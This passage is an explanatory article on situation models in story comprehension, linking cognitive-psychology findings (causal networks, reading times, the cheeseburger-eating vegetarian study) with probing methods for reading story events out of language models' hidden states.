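# Do language models build situation models of stories, and can probing show it?

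## What is a situation model, and what would it take for a language model to have one?

A situation model is a reader's mental representation of the state of affairs that a text describes, including who is present, where they are, and what has happened and why. Psychologists distinguish it from a representation of the text itself. The term comes from a 1983 book by the linguist Teun van Dijk and the psychologist Walter Kintsch. Philip Johnson-Laird's *Mental Models*, published the same year, proposed a closely related idea. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) says that many and perhaps most cognitive psychologists had until then thought of comprehension as building a representation of the text and retrieving it later. The two books shifted attention to the people, places and events that a text is about.

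Language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, answer questions about stories well enough to raise the question of whether they also form something like a situation model. Opinion has been divided. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025), reviewing work from 2022 and 2023, points to errors in situation modelling that people do not make, on texts too short for length to explain them. Those errors come from models of that period, and they do not show what happens inside a model when it gets a story right.

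### One story at three levels

A very short story is enough to separate the ideas involved:

> Ana left the freezer door open. She spent the evening reading. In the morning she found water on the kitchen floor.

Most readers will conclude that ice melted in the freezer and ran onto the floor, although neither ice nor melting appears in the three sentences.

Van Dijk and Kintsch distinguished three levels at which a reader might represent such a text. The lowest is the wording, meaning the exact words and syntax. Rewriting the first sentence as "It was Ana who left the freezer door open" changes the wording and little else.

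The textbase is the level above the wording, and it holds what the text explicitly states as a set of propositions. Kintsch and van Dijk (1978) worked out this level in *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, before they added the situation model to their theory. In psychologists' notation, the textbase of the freezer story is roughly (LEAVE-OPEN ANA DOOR), (PART-OF DOOR FREEZER), (READ ANA), (FIND ANA WATER) and (ON WATER FLOOR), with a few more propositions for the times and the kitchen. As Fletcher and Bloom (1988) describe the theory in *Causal Reasoning in the Comprehension of Simple Narrative Texts*, two propositions are connected only if they refer to the same person, object or event and the reader has held both in short-term memory together. The propositions in this textbase are therefore connected mainly through Ana, and none joins the door to the water. A reader who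 had only the textbase could report who left the door open and where the water was, but not where the water came from.

The situation model supplies the connection. In it, the freezer is in the kitchen, its contents warmed during the night, and the water on the floor is melted ice. The melting is a bridging inference, an unstated event or fact that a reader supplies to connect two statements. It is also a conjecture, since a burst pipe would fit every sentence equally well. A situation model can therefore be wrong about things the text doesn't state.

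Sentences can share referents without describing a coherent situation. Zwaan and Radvansky reproduce a passage that Jerry Samet and Roger Schank wrote in 1984 to make this point. In it, two fishmongers in a Danish town come to blows, one of them has a cousin in prison, he also has a wife who lost her bathing cap, and her car is double-parked. Each sentence picks up something from the one before it, but together they don't form a coherent situation.

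Zwaan and Radvansky also distinguish situation models from schemas. A schema is general knowledge about a kind of situation, such as what usually happens to a freezer with its door open, while a situation model represents a particular freezer on a particular night. Readers use schemas to build situation models. The distinction matters for language models because a system could represent the general fact that ice melts in a warm room without representing anything about Ana's ice.

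### Five dimensions of an event

How much does a situation model contain? An influential answer is the event-indexing model, which Zwaan, Langston and Graesser proposed in 1995 in *The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension*. Its basic units are events, and a reader connects events in memory along five dimensions. Filled in for the freezer story, with guesses marked as such, they look like this:

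| Dimension | Leaving the door open | Reading | Finding the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | That day, before the reading | The evening | The next morning |
| Space | The kitchen (inferred) | Unstated, probably another room | The kitchen |
| Protagonist | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Causation | Starts the thaw (inferred) | No stated effect | Follows from the thaw (inferred) |
| Intention | None; an oversight (inferred) | To read | None; she comes upon it |

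The theory predicts that the more of these indexes a new event shares with what is already in the model, the more easily a reader will integrate it. Zwaan and Radvansky add that the relevant earlier part of the model depends on the index. For time it is the most recent event, while for intention it may be a much earlier goal that the character has yet to reach. They call the representation of the clause being read the current model, and the representation of everything before it the integrated model. Updating means incorporating the current model into the integrated model.

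The last update in the freezer story changes how a reader understands earlier events. When Ana sits down to read, the evening seems uneventful. Once the water appears, the reader has to go back and add a thawing freezer to that evening.

### Causes, and a test for them

Causation needs a stricter definition than the table gives. The usual criterion is "necessity in the circumstances", which Tom Trabasso, Paul van den Broek and their colleagues took from the philosopher J. L. Mackie and applied to stories in 1985. In Fletcher and Bloom's formulation, event A causes event B if, in the circumstances the text describes, B would not have occurred without A. If Ana had shut the door, the ice would have stayed frozen and the floor dry, so by this definition leaving the door open caused the ice to melt and the floor to get wet.

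Cevasco and van den Broek (2019), in *Contributions of Causality Processing Models to the Study of Discourse Comprehension*, list two further conditions. A cause may not come after its effect, and it must still be in operation when the effect occurs. The freezer door meets the second condition only if it stayed open. If someone had shut it after a minute, Ana's carelessness would not explain the water.

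Applying the test to each pair of events yields a causal network. An arrow here means that the later event would not have happened without the earlier one:

Ana leaves the door open → the freezer warms → the ice melts → water runs onto the floor → Ana finds the water.

Two other arrows lead into this chain. One goes from the ice being in the freezer to the melting, and the other goes from Ana entering the kitchen in the morning to her finding the water. The text explicitly states only two of the network's seven items, that Ana left the door open and that she found the water.

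Whether Ana's reading that evening contributed to the flood depends on what she would have done otherwise. If she had been cooking, she would have noticed the door, so the reading contributed. If she had been at the cinema, the reading made no difference. The text doesn't specify the alternative, so the test is inconclusive. Anyone who labels stories for an experiment has to decide cases like this one, and the labels reflect those decisions.

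Cevasco and van den Broek also treat necessity as transitive, so if A is necessary for B and B is necessary for C, then A is necessary for C. This holds along the freezer chain, but not in every case. Suppose an alarm sounds because the door is open, Ana shuts the door, and the ice survives. She could not have shut the door if it had not been open, and the ice would have melted if she had not shut it. But the ice would also have survived if she had never left the door open. Each link that spans several steps therefore needs to be checked separately.

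People usually expect a cause to be sufficient for its effect as well as necessary. In *The role of causal discourse structure in narrative writing*, van den Broek, Linzie and colleagues (2000) call an event sufficient for another if, in the circumstances of the story, the other is likely to follow. In their example, a man named Jimmy walks through a doorway. Walking through is sufficient for his being outside the room. It is necessary for his slamming the door behind him, but not sufficient, since he could have done many other things instead.

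An enabling condition is necessary for an event but not sufficient for it. The ice in Ana's freezer is an enabling condition because there would have been no puddle without it, but ice can sit in a freezer for months without melting. Leaving the door open all night was necessary for the thaw and, given the ice and a warm room, also sufficient. Van den Broek and colleagues regard this combination as the strongest causal relation. Psychologists disagree on whether causes and enabling conditions differ in meaning or only in what a speaker takes for granted. Both count as causal links here, but the distinction matters when a study tests only one of them.

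The necessity test also suggests how to build test materials, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the first sentence is changed to "Ana closed the freezer door" and the rest stays the same, the two versions form a minimal pair, two texts that differ only in the detail under test. In the second version the water is still on the floor, but the freezer no longer explains it.

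### What happens inside a language model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then recomputes that vector in a series of steps called layers. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state. The smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state. Later models have more of both.

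Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers bring in context through an operation called attention. When a layer computes the new hidden state for "water", attention takes a weighted mixture of information from the hidden states of other tokens, so the vector at "water" can come to include information about "freezer" or "open". The weights depend on the text. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute these mixtures in parallel with different weights.

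In most current models, attention reaches only to earlier tokens. The model computes the hidden states of the reading sentence before it gets to "water", and nothing later can change them. If the model revises its representation of the evening after reading about the morning, the revision has to appear in hidden states at "water" or later. An older family of models, which includes BERT and ALBERT, fills in a blank in a text using attention to tokens on both sides of it.

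A model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute a probability for every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to give higher probability to the tokens that actually came next in a large body of text. Companies usually train their models further on instructions and feedback, but the models' basic mechanisms come from learning to predict the next token.

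Researchers often work with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word in its context:

$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{context})$$

A word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1024 has 10. If "water" has a higher surprisal after the closed door than after the open one, the state of the door has affected the prediction.

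*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses word probabilities to test for situation models. Its materials include 192 passages in which one character moves an item from a start location to an end location, and a final sentence concerns what that same character believes. The study's premise is that a language model that builds an accurate situation model should give the end location a higher probability than the start location. This is sound, but a language model that prefers the end location does not necessarily have a situation model, since a preference for the location mentioned last would give the same result unless the materials rule it out.

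### Four requirements

What, then, would count as having one? The definitions above suggest four things to look for:

1. The content of the situation is represented: something in the hidden states corresponds to the door being open or the ice having melted.
2. The representation is updated, so that when an event changes the situation, later hidden states reflect the new state of affairs.
3. Causes are linked to effects. The water is tied to the open door in particular, and does not merely sit beside it in a list.
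4. The model uses the representation when it predicts the next word.

For representation and use there is a careful formal treatment in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", their broader term for an internal representation of whatever lies behind the input. Applied to the freezer, their scheme starts from the situation *W*, which a writer turns into text by some process α. The first part of the network, *f*₁, turns the text into hidden states. A function *g* then maps the hidden states to a short description of the situation: door open or closed, ice frozen or melted, floor dry or wet. A person could also assign that description directly to the situation, by a function φ₁. The network contains a model of the situation if the two routes agree:

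$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

In practice the agreement is approximate. Researchers call *g* a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict a property of the text from hidden states. The probe must be simple, because a complex one might learn that open freezers thaw, and then we could conclude little about the network from the result.

Li and colleagues add that the representation should be learned, meaning that no equally simple function could recover the same description from the input text. The state of the door fails this condition because the word "open" appears in the first sentence. Whether the ice has melted is a better target, but a crude count of words like "freezer" and "open" might still predict it well across a collection of similar stories.

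A language model could meet the requirement for representation without meeting those for updating and causal linking. For example, if we added a sentence in which Ana's brother shuts the freezer at nine o'clock, and a probe applied to the end of the story still found an open door, the hidden states would encode the earlier statement but not the change. Li and colleagues deliberately require only a representation of the current state and leave the effects of actions to later work, so their criteria don't include updating or causal linking.

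A representation could also update perfectly without linking causes to effects. A ledger, for example, could have one line for the door and one for the floor, with each new sentence overwriting the relevant line. After the third sentence it would correctly read "door open, floor wet", but it would read the same if the water had come from a burst pipe. A representation that linked the two facts in Ana's story would have to treat the wet floor differently depending on whether the door was open or closed, even though the sentence about the water is the same in both cases.

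A language model might represent a situation without using that representation. Li and colleagues describe a network whose hidden state has two parts, only one of which contains a model of the world, and whose later layers read only the other part. A probe would find the world model even though it had no effect on the output. In the freezer story, a probe might find a representation of the open door and its link to the water, even if the language model predicted "water" because that word often appears near "freezer" and "floor". To test whether the model uses the representation, researchers need an intervention, which means changing the model's internal activity to see whether its output changes.

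Li and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Alec Radford and others as an example of a successful intervention. The study found a single unit that tracked the sentiment of product reviews in a network trained to predict the next character. Fixing the unit at one value made the network write positive text, and fixing it at another made it write negative text. The unit did not determine which character came next, but Li and colleagues accept such partial control as evidence that a representation matters. They also allow for representations that operate only in a limited domain, and for networks that combine a model of the world with rough heuristics. Similarly, a language model can meet the four requirements to different degrees, and it might meet them for the doors in a story but not for the characters' motives.

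### Why correct answers are not enough

Asking a language model where the water came from, without examining its internals, doesn't establish that it has a situation model. Li and colleagues make this point with a program that predicts every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences. The program never errs, but it would be odd to credit it with a model of the game. A language model has no table of all stories, but it has seen a great many sentences about freezers. Anyone who has the schema could answer the question about Ana's floor with "The ice melted" without reading the story closely.

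Minimal pairs make this kind of success harder. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) uses sentences like "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", where changing "successful" to "available" changes who "he" is. GPT-4, when prompted to reason step by step, got 82% of the individual sentences right, but it got both sentences in a pair right only 67.3% of the time, compared with 94.1% for people. The largest version of ALBERT shifted its preference in the right direction on 81.5% of pairs but chose the correct person in both sentences on only 31.5%. The choice of measure therefore greatly affects how capable a model appears. Even when a model gets both sentences right, Yamakoshi and colleagues claim only that it behaves "as if" it had a situation model. They separate this from the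 stronger claim that it builds the same kind of situation model as people do.

Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's score on the pairs from 51% to 67.3%. But when a model writes "the freezer was open, so the ice would have melted" before it answers, the bridging inference becomes part of the text, where the model can read it. A correct answer reached this way does not show whether the hidden states contained the inference while the model was processing the story.

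Wrong answers are ambiguous too, because a model may represent that the ice has melted but not use that information when it answers, as in the earlier example of the unread half of the hidden state. Outsiders can generally study only the answers of the strongest commercial models. Yamakoshi and colleagues could score GPT-4 through its public interface but could not intervene on its hidden states, so they did their internal analysis on ALBERT, which got far fewer of the pairs right.

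## What do human readers build, and how is it measured?

Correct answers are weak evidence of situation models in people too, because asking about the water on Ana's floor can prompt readers to infer its cause. Psychologists have therefore looked for situation models mostly in memory errors and reading times, which they can measure without asking about the inference.

### Remembering a scene instead of a sentence

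In *Sentence memory*, Bransford, Barclay and Franks (1972) tested whether people remember a sentence's wording or the scene it describes. In their best-known example, some people heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and a fish swam beneath them. Others heard the same sentence with "beside" in place of "on". A later memory test included both sentences with "them" changed to "it", so that the fish swam beneath the log.

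If the turtles are on the log, a fish beneath them is also beneath the log, so the changed sentence describes the same scene as the original. If they are beside the log, it describes a different scene. People given the "on" version tended to mistake the changed sentence for the original, while people given the "beside" version were better at telling the two apart. The change was one word in both cases, so the difference must come from what the sentences describe. Neither original sentence states that the fish passed under the log.

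A direct replication of the experiment in Bulgarian by Rachev (2025) did not find a significant difference of this kind. A public database of replications classes that outcome as uninformative, so it is weak evidence against the original. A memory test is also limited because people may work out where the fish was only when they take the test.

### Reading times and causal distance

Reading times measure comprehension closer to when it happens. Keenan, Baillet and Brown (1984) and Myers, Shinjo and Duffy (1987) had people read pairs of sentences, keeping the second the same and varying the first. In an example from *Causal inference* (Wei and Knoeferle, 2023), the second sentence is "The next day his body was covered with bruises". Before it, people read that Joey's big brother had punched him repeatedly, that Joey had fallen off his bike while racing downhill, or that Joey had gone to a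 neighbour's house to play. They read the second sentence fastest after the punching and slowest after the visit. Across the sentence pairs, reading time rose steadily as the causal connection weakened.

Recall followed a different pattern. *How the Brain Processes Causal Inferences in Text* reports a common finding that people remember moderately related events better than strongly or weakly related ones. The usual explanation is that readers of the bike accident need to make, and can make, a bridging inference that Joey hurt himself when he fell, and that making it adds connections in memory. The punching leaves little to infer, and the visit gives readers little to base an inference on. Reading time and recall therefore aren't interchangeable measures of how well a reader has linked two events.

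Readers of these materials might be responding to associations between words, since "punched" and "bruises" often appear together. *Causal and Semantic Relatedness in Discourse Understanding and Representation* (Wolfe, Magliano and Larsen, 2005) varied causal connection and word association separately. In the study, 52 students read 32 two-sentence stories. Each story ended in a fixed target sentence, such as "He was carried unconscious to a hospital," and had four possible first sentences. The researchers measured association with latent semantic analysis, which represents words as vectors according to how people use them across a large body of text. These vectors were a forerunner of the ones in language models. The table paraphrases the first sentences for one story and gives average results for all 32.

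| First sentence about Malcolm | Causal link to target | Word association with target | Target reading time per syllable | Targets recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He collapsed while treating patients | Strong | High | 376 ms | 81% |
| He was a family doctor | Weak | High | 476 ms | 80% |
| A stray baseball hit his head | Strong | Low | 391 ms | 80% |
| He had a great seat at the baseball game | Weak | Low | 483 ms | 59% |

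A strong causal link cut reading time by almost 100 milliseconds per syllable, while word association made no reliable difference. Recall was worse only for targets with neither kind of connection. Someone who looked at recall alone could easily mistake a word association, such as the one between "doctor" and "hospital", for a causal link.

But in a follow-up experiment that used only weak causal links, Wolfe and colleagues found that word association did speed up reading. Readers also tended to take longer over these targets when both sentences were about Malcolm than when the second was about someone called Jim, although this difference was reliable across stories but not across participants. Readers may have looked for a connection when the story seemed to require one. But Wolfe and colleagues acknowledge that a longer reading time doesn't show that anyone found it. Readers may have merely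 noticed a gap and slowed down.

### Events with many causes and effects

Two-sentence stories can't show how people organise a longer narrative. Trabasso and Sperry (1985) and Trabasso and van den Broek (1985) used the necessity test to draw causal networks for whole stories and counted each event's connections. People judged events with more connections to be more important and remembered them better. The same was true of events on the causal chain from a story's opening to its outcome, compared with events that led to dead ends.

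Fletcher and Bloom's replication shows how large the effect is. They had 48 students read eight ten-sentence stories and recall four of them. In one, a farmer wants to get a stubborn donkey into a barn. He asks his cat to scratch his dog so that the dog will bark and frighten the donkey, but the cat refuses until he drops a stone on its tail. The number of causal connections a proposition had explained 22% of the variation in how often people recalled it, and whether it was on the main causal chain explained 24%. Shared referents, the connections in Kintsch and van Dijk's textbase, explained 2% and added nothing once the causal measures were included. All three together explained 27%, so most of the variation had other sources.

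Fletcher and Bloom also asked how a reader with a small short-term memory could find these connections. Kintsch and van Dijk had proposed that readers hold on to a few propositions chosen by topic and recency. In these stories, that strategy would bring cause and effect together in memory for only 43% of the links. Readers who held on to the latest event that had a cause but no effect yet could detect 61%. This causal strategy also predicted recall better, explaining 31% of the variation compared with 21% for Kintsch and van Dijk's. Also keeping the character's current goal in memory would let readers detect 70% of the links, but it predicted recall less well than the simpler causal strategy. Readers seem to follow the causal chain closely without keeping the character's whole plan in memory.

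Because recall depends on retrieval as well as on what a reader stored, *Network Representations of Causal Relations in Memory for Narrative Texts* (1993) used a recognition task. People recognized an event faster when a causally related event came just before it in the test, even if the two were separated in the story. If readers stored events only as a chain in story order, the separated pairs should not have shown this benefit, so the result favours a network.

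### The vegetarian and the cheeseburger

Albrecht and O'Brien (1993) tested whether readers keep track of information they are no longer thinking about. In their best-known story, Mary is meeting a friend at a restaurant. She is a strict vegetarian in one version and loves junk food in another. The next several sentences describe the restaurant and the wait, so that her diet fades from the reader's attention before she orders a cheeseburger.

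People took longer to read about the order when Mary was a vegetarian. The sentences just before the order don't conflict with it, so a reader who checked each sentence only against the last one or two would notice nothing odd. The design is useful because the critical sentence and the sentences around it are identical in both versions. The example is also the source of the title *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*.

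A later study by O'Brien, Rizzella and colleagues (1998) included versions that explained the conflict away in advance, for example by adding that Mary did not always keep to her diet. Readers still slowed down at the cheeseburger, though less than they did without the explanation. O'Brien and colleagues attribute this to resonance, a process in which the words a person is reading automatically reactivate anything in memory that shares features with them. Wolfe and colleagues describe this process as "dumb" because it ignores whether the reactivated information is relevant to the situation. On this account, "cheeseburger" reactivates "vegetarian" even when the story has already resolved the conflict. A slowdown therefore shows that the earlier statement is active again, but it doesn't by itself show that the reader's current model of Mary contains a contradiction.

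### How much do readers infer unprompted?

If we add ten sentences about Ana's evening to the freezer story, the freezer door is far back in the text by the time she finds the water. Would someone reading only to pass the time still connect the water to the door?

McKoon and Ratcliff (1992) defended the minimalist hypothesis that readers without a special goal automatically make only two kinds of inference: those that rest on quickly available information, and those needed to make sense of sentences close together. On this view, a reader might never think of the freezer, because the sentences about Ana waking up, going to the kitchen and finding water make sense together. Graesser, Singer and Trabasso (1994) took the opposite, constructionist position that readers routinely try to explain why events happen and why characters act as they do, and will look well back in a story for the answer.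 On this view, the reader should search for an explanation of the water.

Some of the best evidence for minimalism comes from inferences that people could easily make but apparently don't. In an earlier study (1986), McKoon and Ratcliff had people read about an actress who falls from a fourteenth-storey window, then asked whether certain words had appeared in the text. Readers who had inferred that she died should have struggled to reject "dead". The effect was weak, and McKoon and Ratcliff concluded that readers had stored only a vague idea, such as that something bad had happened. Wolfe and colleagues cite another result that favours minimalism, from Fletcher, Chrysler and others in 1995. When two clauses already shared a referent, a causal connection between them didn't further improve memory under normal reading, but it did when people had to explain how the clauses were related.

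Graesser and colleagues' theory concerns how readers explain what has already happened. It doesn't predict that they routinely infer what will happen next, so the actress example counts less against it than it might seem to. Suh and Trabasso (1993) provide better evidence about how readers explain past events. In one of their stories, Betty wants to give her mother a present. She either buys one or finds everything too expensive, and later she knits a sweater. If she couldn't buy a present, the sweater is a second attempt at the same goal. After reading about the knitting, people recognised the original goal faster in that version than in the one where she had already bought a present. The goal was far back in the text in both versions, so distance can't explain the difference.

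Children also seem to bring their own knowledge to stories. In *Children's spontaneous inferences about time and causality in narrative*, Tillman, Tulagan and Sullivan told two-event stories to children aged 3 to 7, then unexpectedly asked them to retell the stories. The children were more likely to change a story when its causal relations conflicted with what they knew about the world. They had no reason to prepare for the retelling, but they may have made some of the changes during it rather than while listening.

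The cheeseburger result doesn't settle the debate between the two sides. A strict minimalist account, which limits readers to the last couple of sentences, can't explain why they slow down. Resonance can explain it without a search for an explanation, if "Mary" and "cheeseburger" make her diet quickly available again. The two sides still disagree mostly about whether readers search for causes that the current words don't bring to mind. Based on the experiments, Ana's readers will probably make the connection if the kitchen or the water reminds them of the freezer, but the evidence is less clear if nothing does.

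### Readers who settle for less

Both positions assume that readers understand each sentence correctly. Fernanda Ferreira and her colleagues questioned this, proposing that people often do only "good-enough" processing and stop at an interpretation that is adequate for the task, even if it doesn't match the text. Christianson, Hollingworth, Ferreira and others (2001) used sentences such as "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed." Grammatically, Anna is dressing herself. Many people said afterwards that she had dressed the baby, while also correctly saying that the baby had spit up on the bed. They had corrected their first interpretation enough to understand who spit up, but still believed that Anna had dressed the baby, which was part of the original mistake.

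Many readers notice no problem with the sentence "More people have been to Russia than I have," an example from *What does it mean to understand language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025). It sounds like an ordinary comparison but has no coherent meaning. *Situation models in naturalistic comprehension* (2015) concludes from behavioural and brain data that reading with a situation model differs in kind from reading without one, which implies that people sometimes read without one.

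The human standard is therefore a range of behaviour that depends on the text and the reader's purpose. If a language model misses a contradiction, it matters whether people reading the same text at a normal pace would have caught it.

### What the brain adds

Brain imaging gives some independent support for distinguishing between understanding sentences and tracking a story. In most people, a network of regions in the left frontal and temporal lobes responds strongly to speech and writing, and hardly at all to arithmetic, music or logic. According to Casto and colleagues, this language network responds about as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a plausible sentence about walking a dog, so its activity apparently doesn't depend on whether a sentence describes something possible.

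The language network also doesn't seem to follow a plot. *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network* describes an experiment in which people listened to a story either intact or with its paragraphs, sentences or words scrambled. The researchers measured how closely activity in each brain region matched across listeners. If scrambling the paragraphs disrupts the match in a region, activity there must depend on what came paragraphs earlier. The regions sensitive to this longer structure resembled the default network, a set of areas also active when people remember the past or imagine a scene. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, add that the default network also follows wordless stories, while the language network doesn't appear to track structure above the clause.

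Evidence from brain damage supports the same conclusion. Mahowald and colleagues report that some people who lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still play chess and reason about cause and effect.

There is less evidence on causation. *The causal structure and computational value of narratives* (Chen and Bornstein, 2024) reviews a study in which people watched scrambled films and reported when something suddenly made sense. Those moments coincided with causal connections between events, and default-network activity rose with the feeling of comprehension. In another study, people retold films they had seen, and parts of the network were more active for events with more causal connections.

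Chen and Bornstein note that the default network is also involved in memory, so its activity could reflect better memory for causally connected events while another region does the causal reasoning. They also point out that raters usually identify causal links after the story is over. If a wizard sends a letter and the king later receives it, raters will mark a link, but readers are unlikely to stop and reason about it. The same caution applies to any study that compares a language model with human causal ratings. Studies that ask for causal judgements during the scan avoid the delay, but they still prompt participants to think about causes. In *Making sense of discourse* (2006), for instance, participants judged the causal coherence of short scenarios as they read them, so the results may not reflect what they would have done unprompted.

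From these findings, Casto and colleagues propose that the language network builds a shallow representation of meaning and, when deeper understanding is needed, exports it to other regions that model minds, objects and places. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. It also leaves open how a transformer might do this, since a language model doesn't necessarily need separate parts just because people use separate regions. Mahowald and colleagues note that researchers can predict activity in the language network from language models' hidden states. But the language network doesn't seem to follow the plot, so a language model's resemblance to it is poor evidence of a situation model.

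### Comparing people with language models

A transformer does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so it doesn't slow down at a difficult sentence the way human readers do. Researchers usually compare human reading times with the model's surprisal at each word instead. Smith and Levy (2013) found that reading time rises roughly in proportion to a word's surprisal, which makes the comparison reasonable. But Oh and Schuler (2023) found that surprisal from larger transformers, which predict text better, fitted human reading times less well than surprisal from smaller ones, partly because the larger models predicted rare words such as names more easily than people do.

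Recall has no close equivalent in language models. A person retelling the farmer's story no longer has the text, whereas a transformer can usually attend to every word of it. The nearest internal measure is whether a probe can recover an event from the model's hidden states at later points in the story. For word completion, where people supply the next or missing word, the natural counterpart is the probability the model gives each word. The table lists these pairings and the one for question answering.

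| Human measure | Model measure | What the pairing assumes | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time for a sentence | Surprisal of its words | Whatever makes a sentence hard to integrate also makes it improbable | Readers may slow down because they are building a bridge or because they notice a gap; surprisal may reflect word association alone |
| Recall of an event | Probe accuracy for that event, from later hidden states | Events that are central to a reader's memory are also easier to decode | People forget and reconstruct, while the model still has the text; a probe can recover information the model doesn't use |
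| Word completion | Probability of each possible next word | The share of people who choose a word and the model's probability for it measure the same expectation | Small groups of people can't give reliable estimates for unlikely words; a high probability may come from a familiar phrase |
| Answers to questions | Answers to the same questions | The answer draws on a representation formed during reading | The question can prompt the inference in both; general knowledge may be enough; people also make good-enough errors |

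## How does a probe read the events of a story out of a language model?

Nothing in a language model's hidden states is marked "door" or "ice", so researchers use probes to work out what the numbers represent.

### A probing experiment from start to finish

Suppose we want to know whether hidden states reflect that the freezer door is open. The experiment has six steps:

1. Choose a property with a definite answer, here whether the door is open or closed when the story ends.
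2. Collect a few hundred stories about doors, gates and windows, half of them open at the end, and label each one.
3. Run the language model on every story. The model is frozen, meaning that its internal numbers stay as training left them.
4. Save the hidden state at one token and layer, for example the last full stop at layer 15.
5. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the saved vector.
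6. Measure how often the classifier is right about stories that played no part in the fitting.

The usual classifier is logistic regression. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, used it to read from hidden states whether the answer to a causal question is yes or no. For the door it takes this form:

$$P(\text{open} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

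The hidden state **h** might contain 4,096 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight from **w**, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and uses σ to turn the total into a probability. Thousands of weights could fit a few hundred stories by chance, so the fitting procedure penalises large weights. **w** is a direction in the space of hidden states. The further a hidden state lies along this direction, the higher the predicted probability that the door is open.

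When stories are scarce, researchers divide them into groups called folds. They fit the probe on all the folds but one, test it on the remaining fold, and repeat until they have tested on each. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* does this with 25 pairs of stories. The two stories in a pair go into the same fold and are identical except for a passage that makes a later sentence either fit or clash.

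Splitting a minimal pair between the training and test folds would make the probe's accuracy misleading. The open-door and closed-door stories share nearly all their words, so their hidden states are similar. If the probe trains on the open version and learns to associate the kitchen and the ice, rather than the door, with the label "open", it will also label the closed version "open", whether or not the hidden state reflects the door. If the two stories were paraphrases with the same label, the same probe would be correct. When both stories in a minimal pair are in the test fold, a probe that recognises only the topic gets one right and one wrong, which is no better than guessing.

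A stricter score uses pairs of prompts and counts a pair only if the probe gets both prompts right. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) uses pairs that repeat the same evidence word for word and change only the causal question. Linear probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose among four labels with about 66% accuracy, averaged over the labels, but got both prompts right in only 18 to 21 of the 49 pairs.

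The choice of layer can also inflate a probe's reported accuracy. If researchers try forty layers and report the best, some of its lead over the others will be luck. Ding and Zhang avoided this by using one set of questions to choose the layer and reporting accuracy on another.

### Where in the story to look

A researcher can probe for the state of the door at any token from "open" onwards, and the result can depend on which token they choose. The probes in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* reached about 80% accuracy at the last token of the sentence that fitted or clashed with the rest of the story. At the end of the story, accuracy for the smaller models was close to chance.

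One explanation is that the distinction fades as the model processes more text. Another is that it remains in the hidden states of the earlier sentence, where attention can reach it when needed.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism of this kind in Meta's open-weight model Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters fill containers with different drinks. At the token for each drink, the model stores information about who filled which container. When the model is then asked about a character, attention at the last token uses matching information to find and retrieve the right drink. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this is useful because the model processes the story before it reaches the question. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) likewise found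 that models gather the contents of a box only once the text makes clear which box matters.

A probe's failure at the end of a story is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the information. *Excess Separability* (2026) explains that such a failure shows only that a linear probe can't recover the property at that point. The information could be at another token, or in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up.

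### From properties to relations

One hidden state may be enough to read a property, such as whether the freezer door is open. To probe for a relation between two events, such as whether the open door caused the puddle, researchers have to label pairs of events, including pairs from the same story with no causal link, and the probe has to distinguish the cause from the effect. Either event alone must not be enough to predict the label. If every open freezer in the data leads to a puddle, a probe for the causal link may detect only that the door is open.

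The simplest approach treats a relation as a property of a whole sentence. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) trains linear probes on 10,000 sentences such as "the watch is to the right of the radio", with labels for left, right, above and below. This works because each sentence contains only one relation. But the causal network for Ana's story has seven events and conditions, which make 21 pairs, and a probe has to show which pairs are connected.

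Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, solve this by comparing the hidden states of two items. Their probe learns a matrix *B*, which maps hidden states into a smaller space, and one arrow **p**ᵣ for each type of relation *r*. For items *i* and *j* it computes:

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}_{ij} = B(\mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{h}_j), \qquad \text{distance} = \|\boldsymbol{\delta}_{ij}\|, \qquad \text{match with } r = \frac{\boldsymbol{\delta}_{ij}\cdot\mathbf{p}_r}{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}_{ij}\|\,\|\mathbf{p}_r\|}$$

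The distance indicates whether two items are related, and the direction indicates how. In one text, a ball is left of a plane and below a shirt. The ball is one step from each, while the plane and the shirt are two steps apart because only the ball connects them. Fitting adjusts *B* so that the distances follow the same order as these step counts. It also makes the difference between two items line up with the arrow for "left of" when that relation holds, and point the opposite way when the relation is reversed.

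Related items also tend to be close together in a text, so a probe could succeed by measuring the distance between words. To prevent this, Diego-Simón and colleagues randomised the order of the sentences, and sometimes wrote "Joseph is the son of James" instead of "James is the dad of Joseph". They then ended each text with a list of all the items in a fixed order, and took the hidden states from that list.

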